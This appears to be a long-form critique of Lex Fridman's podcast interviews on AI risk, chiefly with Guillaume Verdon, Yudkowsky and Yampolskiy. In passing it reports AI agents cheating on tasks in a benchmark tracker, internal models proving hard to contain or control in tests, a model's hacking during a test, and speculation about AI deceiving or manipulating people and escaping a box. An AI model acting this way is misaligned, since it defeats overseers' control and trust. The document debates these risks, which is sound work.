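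Fridman objected that buyers don't have perfect information and that some people act in bad faith (57:21). Verdon said this was why society needs free speech and free information. These help when outsiders can discover a fault, but they do much less for people who never bought the product. Liability also cannot work properly if the damage far exceeds what the company could pay.

The market's record so far is mixed. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Companies can make models that rarely cheat, but three years after the interview the market had not driven out models that cheated in more than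 half of their runs.

Fridman then brought up Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Verdon that AI development resembles evolution. But Hendrycks thinks natural selection would favour AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction (53:54). Verdon answered that people do the selecting, because they keep running the AIs that are useful to them, just as they bred wolves into friendly, obedient dogs (55:01).

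This describes the market for chatbots reasonably well. But dogs never became cleverer than their breeders, and breeders could see which puppies bit people. Buyers of AI select for what looks useful, and an AI that hides its mistakes may look more useful than one that admits them. Companies that compete hard may also hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do. Verdon said only that it was "not clear" to him that pure AI would win out over humans working with AI, which does not show that it wouldn't.

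When Fridman worried about unintended consequences, Verdon pointed to the size of the benefits. He described the choice as between building these technologies and giving up all their benefits, which leaves out every policy that would slow some of them down or add conditions. Fridman asked if there was a middle ground between a complete stop and "all systems go" (56:58), and Verdon said the market would be cautious by itself.

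He was more moderate later in the interview. He said the best balance between centralisation and decentralisation is always somewhere in the middle, and that e/acc pushes hard in one direction because others push in the other (1:51:05). He also said he would probably support work on AI safety if nobody else was doing it (2:11:44). This position is much more sensible than the one he bases on physics. It also means that e/acc should push less hard if the other side loses influence.

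### His answers to the four proposals

Verdon had already accepted the idea of liability, at least in general terms, before Fridman read him the four proposals on managing AI risks (38:58). He expected independent auditors to appear without a law requiring them, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. Gray Swan's tracker fits that prediction quite well, although a private tester has no right to inspect models that a company does not release.

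Verdon rejected spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, calling the figure arbitrary, and said companies would spend whatever they needed to compete. He never directly addressed the proposal that companies should have to adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models. That proposal is the hardest of the four to leave to customers, because they may not know that the capabilities exist.

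Instead, he warned that governments and big AI companies could form a cartel, and asked for a "separation of AI and state" (40:54).

### Concentrated power

Verdon considers the concentration of AI in very few hands one of the biggest existential risks (1:02:25). He thinks history gives much better evidence for this danger than for those in science fiction, because people with too much power have often done terrible things. He compares society to a quantum computer, which protects information by spreading it out so that damage in one place does not destroy it. He says OpenAI's near-collapse the month before showed what happens when a few board members have too much control.

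His remedy is open-source AI that stays close behind the leading companies, so that no company can dominate the market (43:09). He also worries about hardware, since Nvidia dominates AI chips and depends on one manufacturer in Taiwan (45:35).

Fridman asked whether AGI itself could become the dictator (1:04:43). He suggested that people might let it allocate resources because it was better at the job, and that it might then decide humans were dispensable. Verdon replied that central control has never worked best. If 10,000 employees all reported to one chief executive, he said, even an AI would struggle to take in all the information, which is why companies have layers of managers (1:07:09).

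That is a good argument against one mind making every decision, but a weaker one against one mind holding power, because dictators have layers of managers too. An AI could also run thousands of copies of itself, which might share its goals more reliably than human managers share their boss's. Fridman hoped that AGI could fail only in ways that human organisations also can (1:12:04), and Verdon answered by listing OpenAI's competitors.

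Later events have given Verdon's fear more support. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Open models can therefore be close to the best public models and still be far behind the leading companies' unreleased ones.

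But according to the same article, those internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests, which makes his remedy look worse. Releasing them would spread the danger along with the power. Keeping them private means fewer people could misuse them, though it also leaves a few companies with extraordinary power. Outside inspection would help with both problems, but Verdon wants the government to stay out.

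### How quickly AI could take off

Verdon doubts that AI will have a fast takeoff. He expects "one big exponential", in which AI keeps growing by a similar factor, rather than a singularity in which growth becomes infinite on a particular date (42:35). He says that people who expect AI to start building tiny robots soon after it reaches human level underestimate how hard it is to control matter. He has applied AI to such problems for nearly a decade, and thinks an AI would be slowed down by the need for many experiments or for simulations that take a lot of computing power (2:25:09).

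In November 2026, METR, which measures what AI models can do, published figures that are consistent with the exponential growth Verdon describes, but not with the reassurance he draws from it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. Public models had gone from completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, in March 2025, to completing tasks that take up to 27 hours.

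These are mostly software tasks, so they do not refute his point about the physical world. But an AI could do a lot of damage through computers alone, and exponential growth this fast might leave governments little time to respond.

### Why he has no p(doom)

When Fridman asked Verdon for his p(doom), Verdon refused to give one and called the calculation sloppy (57:56). He said evolution made people pay more attention to frightening futures, so they imagine too many of those and too few good ones.

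Verdon also argued that civilisation is a chaotic system, in which small errors in what someone knows grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a million doubled every day, it would be as large as the thing being measured after about 20 days. He joked that anyone who could predict civilisation would be rich from trading shares.

Fridman replied that people can still reason from history and human nature about how a powerful technology might hurt them (1:01:23). Verdon seems to agree when it supports his case, because a minute later he compared probabilities himself, saying that authoritarian control of AI was much more likely than the disasters doomers fear.

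He asks doomers to list each step that leads to extinction and give its probability (1:03:23). This is useful because a story with many steps can sound more likely than it is. If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance, given the steps before it, their combined chance is 59 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 3 percent.

But this gives the probability of only one route. If there were ten independent routes with a 3 percent chance each, the chance that at least one happened would be about 26 percent. Splitting a route into more steps also makes it look less likely if people forget to raise the probability of each step. Verdon's good future has steps as well: AI has to stay useful to people, power has to stay spread out, and competition has to reward safety. He does not give a probability for any of them.

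Verdon's appeal to chaos is hard to reconcile with his claim that, according to the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically" (14:58). He could answer that chaos only rules out detailed predictions. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next January, but anyone can safely predict that January in Montreal will be colder than July. That is a fair defence, but people can make that prediction because they have a good theory of the seasons and many past winters to check it against. Verdon has neither for civilisations with AGI. And if chaos allows rough predictions of growth, it also allows rough predictions of disaster. His doubts about precise p(doom) figures are reasonable, as Andreessen's were, but they apply just as much to his own optimism.

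### The Leahy debate and Extropic's chips

In early 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the show notes for *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, Verdon stressed growth, adaptability and the dangers of too much legislation and central control. They also discussed leaded petrol and whether any technology should be banned. Leaded petrol is an awkward case for Verdon's view of markets, because companies sold it for decades while it poisoned people who had no say, and it took government bans to get rid of it.

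*On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a commentary, uses the name "Actually Based Beff Jezos" for a more moderate persona Verdon showed in the debate. He is similarly divided in Fridman's interview, where he wants balance but also says civilisation must grow or die.

Verdon told Fridman that e/acc was a matter of "up versus down" and was neither left-wing nor right-wing (2:26:53). He has since become openly partisan. In a November 2026 post he accused the Democratic Party of allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

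Extropic has continued to work on its chips, whose fluctuating bits make use of random noise. Quantum computers have to suppress such noise, which takes enormous resources, and Verdon left the field partly for that reason. Generative AI often has to pick at random from many possible outputs, some more likely than others, and Extropic's bits could do this with less energy than an ordinary chip, which has to calculate each choice.

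In October 2025 Verdon and his colleagues estimated that their design could match graphics processors on a simple image test while using about 10,000 times less energy. The figure came from an analysis of the design, and the test is far easier than running a leading chatbot. Verdon hopes that denser computing will let AI run everywhere instead of in a few huge data centres (1:07:09). That might happen, but the companies that own those data centres could buy the chips too.

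## How Fridman treated accelerationists and safety advocates

Fridman did fairly well at inviting both accelerationists and safety advocates, but his questioning was less even. He pressed Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy civilisation, much harder than he pressed Verdon.

### The guests he chose

The table covers Fridman's main interviews from March 2023 to July 2025 with guests who had a clear position on the risks of AI.

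| Date | Episode | Guest | Position on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 367 | Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI; accepts some risk of extinction but is building AGI |
| March 2023 | 368 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Expects superhuman AI to kill everyone; wants governments to stop it |
| April 2023 | 371 | Max Tegmark | Heads the Future of Life Institute; wants a pause |
| June 2023 | 386 | Marc Andreessen | Rejects the fear of extinction; wants faster development |
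| June 2023 | 387 | George Hotz | Hacker and entrepreneur; fears the people who control AI more than AI itself |
| November 2023 | 400 | Elon Musk | Warns of extinction; runs an AI company |
| December 2023 | 407 | Guillaume Verdon | Refuses to estimate the risk; wants faster development |
| March 2024 | 416 | Yann LeCun | Meta's chief AI scientist at the time; rejects the fear of extinction and favours open-source AI |
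| March 2024 | 419 | Sam Altman | As before |
| June 2024 | 431 | Roman Yampolskiy | Thinks nobody can control superintelligence, so nobody should build it |
| November 2024 | 452 | Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic; considers the risks serious but builds leading models |
| January 2025 | 458 | Marc Andreessen | As before |
| June 2025 | 471 | Sundar Pichai | Runs Google; thinks the risk is high but that people will deal with it |
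| July 2025 | 475 | Demis Hassabis | Runs Google DeepMind; thinks the risk is real and wants caution |

Three of these 14 interviews were with people who wanted to stop or pause AI development, and five were with people who mostly dismissed the danger of extinction. The other six were with heads of AI companies who took the danger seriously and built AI anyway. The selection can look biased in either direction, depending on how those six are classified. It favors the worried side nine to five if they count as worried, and the builders 11 to three if they count as builders.

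Two other patterns depend less on that choice. Everyone in the table after June 2024 wanted to keep building, and two of the three guests who wanted to stop, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, are among the most pessimistic people in the field. Bengio and Hinton, whose milder proposals Fridman read to Verdon, are both missing from the table. *Lexicap*, AI researcher Karpathy's collection of automatic transcripts, lists Tegmark as Fridman's first guest and Bengio as his fourth, but Bengio came to discuss deep learning, years before he began warning about extinction. A listener could easily conclude that people either expect near-certain doom or see little to worry about.

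### Yudkowsky and the human data

Yudkowsky appeared on *Lex Fridman Podcast* #368 the day after *Time* published his article about stopping AI. He had plenty of time to make his case. The episode's outline lists 43 minutes on alignment and another 52 on how AGI might kill people.

In a thought experiment, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a box on a computer that belonged to much slower and stupider aliens, and to work out what he would do. He wanted Fridman to feel what it is like to be far more intelligent than someone else. Fridman struggled to answer and kept moving to other subjects, and Yudkowsky kept bringing him back.

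Fridman later objected, reasonably, that chatbots might absorb much of what makes people human because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky called that writing a mere shadow of humanity. Fridman asked whether it was "a Jungian shadow", after Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. He meant that the text might contain more of people's inner lives than Yudkowsky allowed.

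Yudkowsky replied that the text would teach an alien a lot about what people are like inside, but that learning to predict human writing would not make the alien human. An actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone, and likewise an AI could play a kind person without being kind. This answers the claim that human data guarantees human values, but it doesn't rule out that the data affects a model's values, and neither man had evidence of how much.

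Fridman's gentler questions sometimes worked better. He asked Yudkowsky whether people would recognise AGI when they saw it, and then whether a sudden shift might make it obvious. Yudkowsky admitted that he had expected something like that, because he had thought researchers would need a further discovery to reach general intelligence. Instead, GPT-4 was probably the same basic design as GPT-3 with far more computing power, and it was somewhere near the threshold of general intelligence. "That is not quite how I expected it to play out," he said. Fridman got this concession without arguing, and it was important because gradual progress gives people more time to notice problems.

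### Yampolskiy and the missing evidence

Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who studies AI safety. Fridman introduces him in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* by saying that engineers who build AI usually put p(doom) between 1 and 20 percent, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent with many more nines.

At 30:14 in his interview with Yampolskiy, Fridman read out part of a tweet in which LeCun argued that open research is the best way to understand and reduce the risks of AI, and that people control those risks because they decide what AI to build. Fridman asked Yampolskiy to argue for LeCun's view and then against it. "I cannot make a case that he's right," Yampolskiy said. He argued that developers no longer design AI in detail. They feed a model data and computing power, let it grow like a plant, and then spend years finding out what it can do.

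Fridman then returned to LeCun's point about open research. Yampolskiy agreed that open-source software had worked well in the past. But he said AI was changing from a tool into an agent that makes its own decisions, so publishing it would be like handing weapons to psychopaths. Fridman replied that existing AI was nothing like a nuclear weapon. He said it was improving gradually, so researchers could study weak systems in the open, and people could regulate once something alarming happened. He added, "I haven't seen any illustration of significant damage done by intelligent AI systems" (34:50).

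Yampolskiy answered that AI accidents are always in proportion to what the AI can do, so the failures of weak systems are small. He also said small accidents work like vaccines. He thought that if an AI killed 12 people, everyone would notice that smoking kills far more and carry on.

Fridman is right that gradual progress should produce warnings, but people also have to act on them, as Yampolskiy rightly says. OpenAI's hacking test later in 2024 fits both views, because the company openly reported what o1 had done and released the model anyway. That was probably reasonable for such a mild case. But nobody had agreed beforehand how bad an incident would have to be for companies to stop, and Fridman's plan depends on someone deciding that.

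Fridman doubted that a model could become uncontrollable without earlier models giving any sign of it, and he asked Yampolskiy about this four times between 39:58 and 46:51. He compared it to a leap from a system that helps people write emails to one that destroys civilisation. Yampolskiy said that a model might become dangerous during training, before anyone tested it, and that testers can only look for abilities they have thought of. He gave the example of someone who can multiply 20-digit numbers in their head, which nobody would discover without asking.

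That shows how a model could have a hidden skill, but not that the skill is likely to be the ability to defeat everyone on Earth. Fridman said he was still struggling with this. His persistence made the disagreement much clearer than a single question would have.

### How he questioned Verdon

Fridman put strong arguments to Verdon too, crediting the four policy proposals to Bengio and Hinton and the argument from natural selection to Hendrycks. He also asked whether e/acc was a cult (1:54:45). Verdon said its members call thermodynamics their god and sometimes do "cult-like things", but they have no robes or ceremonies, and anyone can leave and start a rival version.

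Fridman also asked how Verdon could admire Musk, who has warned for years that AI might be an existential risk (2:07:26). Verdon admitted this was somewhat contradictory. He thought Musk mainly feared that OpenAI would monopolise AI, and told people to look at what Musk builds, not only at what he says.

The difference was that Fridman moved on when Verdon gave a weak answer. When Verdon offered free speech as the cure for dishonest markets, Fridman went on to p(doom). When Verdon skipped the proposal on dangerous capabilities, Fridman asked about monopolies instead. Near the end, Fridman asked what had gone wrong with effective altruism that might also go wrong with e/acc (2:33:02). Verdon described how effective altruists had gained money and power, and said of e/acc that its supporters believe in competitors keeping each other in check. He never said how e/acc itself could go wrong, and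 Fridman next asked him about his perfect working day.

Fridman also asked the accelerationists for evidence much less often. He repeatedly asked Yampolskiy for examples of damage that AI had done, but never asked Verdon for a case in which the market had made a dangerous technology safe without regulation. He asked Verdon why it was "intuitive" that the laws of physics favour complex life (12:21), but not whether anyone had shown that they favour faster AI development.

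Some of this is fair, since someone who claims near-certainty of extinction should expect a lot of questions, and Fridman told Yampolskiy that he was just playing devil's advocate with many of his objections (1:01:34). But Verdon's claim that physics itself favours his side was also enormous and deserved the same treatment. Fridman was more persistent with Andreessen over the atomic spies, so he was not always soft on accelerationists.

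### Claims he let pass

When discussing effective altruism, Verdon claimed that its followers were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI". Before the board dismissed Altman, it had six members, including him. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had clear ties to effective altruism. They needed the votes of two other directors to remove Altman, and both women had lost their seats by the time Verdon spoke. Effective altruists had influenced the board before the dismissal but had not controlled it, and they had even less influence afterwards.

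Verdon also told Fridman that AI safety supporters had proposed "a global panopticon" that would watch everything (2:12:43). A panopticon is a prison where a guard can see every prisoner at any time. Fridman did not ask who had proposed the global panopticon, and only agreed that history contains bad examples of such control.

The source is probably Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", since bayeslord had used the same word when complaining about the paper earlier in 2023. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning helpful, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, unless the civilisation changes how it governs itself.

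Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from metal, glass and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people, and punishing them afterwards would be too late. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually invent something that makes such devastation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other.

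Bostrom then imagines a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of weapon-making, and officials check anything suspicious. He thinks something this extreme might be the only protection against some black balls. But he warns that it could support a tyranny, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The paper is about dangerous inventions in general, and AI is mainly a tool for running the surveillance.

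Verdon was therefore worried about a real and disturbing paper, but he presented one philosopher's conditional argument as a proposal from AI safety supporters in general. The policies Fridman had read to him earlier, such as independent audits, included nothing like it.

Verdon was also misleading about President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He suggested that it would put open-source models under government control and make everybody register their graphics processors (2:09:59). The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters with tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a hobbyist with a few processors had nothing to register. It also directed officials to study the risks and benefits of models that anyone can download. Fridman moved on to how people caricature e/acc.

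Fridman also let some of Yampolskiy's claims pass. Yampolskiy said that everyone in charge of safety at the AI companies had gone home (1:32:08). Fridman defended the companies' engineers as people who worry constantly about safety, but did not question the claim about departures. OpenAI had just lost the two leaders of its team on controlling superintelligence, but one, Jan Leike, had announced days before the episode came out that he was joining Anthropic to do similar work.

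Yampolskiy also said that visits by technologically advanced civilisations to less advanced ones resulted in genocide "every single time" (1:43:23). This is false. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, for example, and Japan became an industrial power within a few decades. Fridman replied only that some genocides are worse than others.

Fridman did correct Yampolskiy at times. When Yampolskiy imagined someone introducing cars that killed 100,000 Americans a year, Fridman said the actual number was 30,000 to 40,000. He also questioned a forecast of AGI by 2026, asking how the prediction markets defined AGI and how well they had predicted self-driving cars. He left false claims from both sides unchallenged, but Verdon's did more damage because they misrepresented opponents who were not there to answer.

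### What Fridman thinks

Fridman is an optimist who takes the danger seriously. He told listeners before the Yampolskiy interview that he expected a good future, partly because of technology, but that nobody should pursue it "with blinders on". When Yampolskiy pressed him for the probability that AI would be dangerous, he said only that it was "definitely not like 1 or 0%" (1:39:39). The day before he interviewed Verdon, he asked his followers for their own p(doom), and their answers were split between very likely and very unlikely.

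Fridman is optimistic partly because he believes that people facing a danger usually find a defence, though he thinks AI safety is hard partly because nobody has seen exactly what to defend against (52:57). In June 2024 he also thought AGI was still far away, and doubted that existing methods could produce an AI that made its own decisions and deceived everyone about them. He suspected that companies would not want to build something they couldn't control, because they couldn't make money from it.

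The last point is weaker than it sounds. A company that wants to keep control of its AI could still lose it by accident, or because it was hurrying to beat a rival. Yampolskiy similarly argued that a company only has to be slightly better than its competitors to capture more of the profits, so it has a reason to risk everyone else's safety.

Fridman worries more about AI manipulating people, which he thinks would be much easier for it than taking over robots (21:54). He also fears that people will slowly hand over their decisions to AI until companies or governments can control how they think. This concern about concentrated power is close to Verdon's, and it may help explain why Fridman didn't challenge the panopticon claim.

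### Whether he is too gentle

Lopatto's complaint that Fridman is a "softball interviewer" fits much of the Verdon conversation, but not the Yampolskiy one. Huet's point about the show's appeal to technology executives is harder to dismiss. Fridman opened his second interview with Andreessen by calling him a "visionary tech leader" and saying "let's start with optimism", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. Fridman's first question to Yampolskiy was how likely AI was to destroy civilisation. Both openings suited the guests, but the one for Andreessen did not require him to defend anything.

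Fridman has answered this kind of criticism. Introducing his 2025 podcast interview with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, he denied being attracted to power or access. "I do not idolize anyone, especially those in power," he said, adding that he wants to explore the good and bad in every person, whether a national leader or a truck driver. But in the same introduction he praised Modi's kindness, humour and inner peace, and he then told Modi that he had fasted for almost two days in honour of the conversation, so a listener could reasonably doubt that he was ready to explore Modi's faults.

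Fridman defended his interviewing better when he spoke to Verdon. After Verdon said that social media rewards polarisation, Fridman said he tries to keep long conversations going anyway (2:00:42). He also said he believes in "rigorous empathy", which means seriously imagining what it is like to hold someone else's view and taking that thought experiment further and further (2:42:46). He was talking about anonymous accounts, but the phrase also describes his interviewing well.

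Empathy of this kind helps people explain themselves. Verdon conceded that AI safety work has some value, and Yudkowsky admitted that AI progress had surprised him. Both would have been less likely to say so to a hostile interviewer. But an interviewer can understand a view without accepting the factual claims made for it. Fridman could have been just as kind and still asked Verdon which effective altruists controlled OpenAI's board.

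Someone from the other side could also have asked the questions. Fridman has hosted debates on climate change and on Israel and Palestine, but he interviewed Andreessen, Verdon, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy separately. Verdon told him that e/acc was ready for serious debates (1:59:47), and within months Verdon debated Leahy on another podcast.
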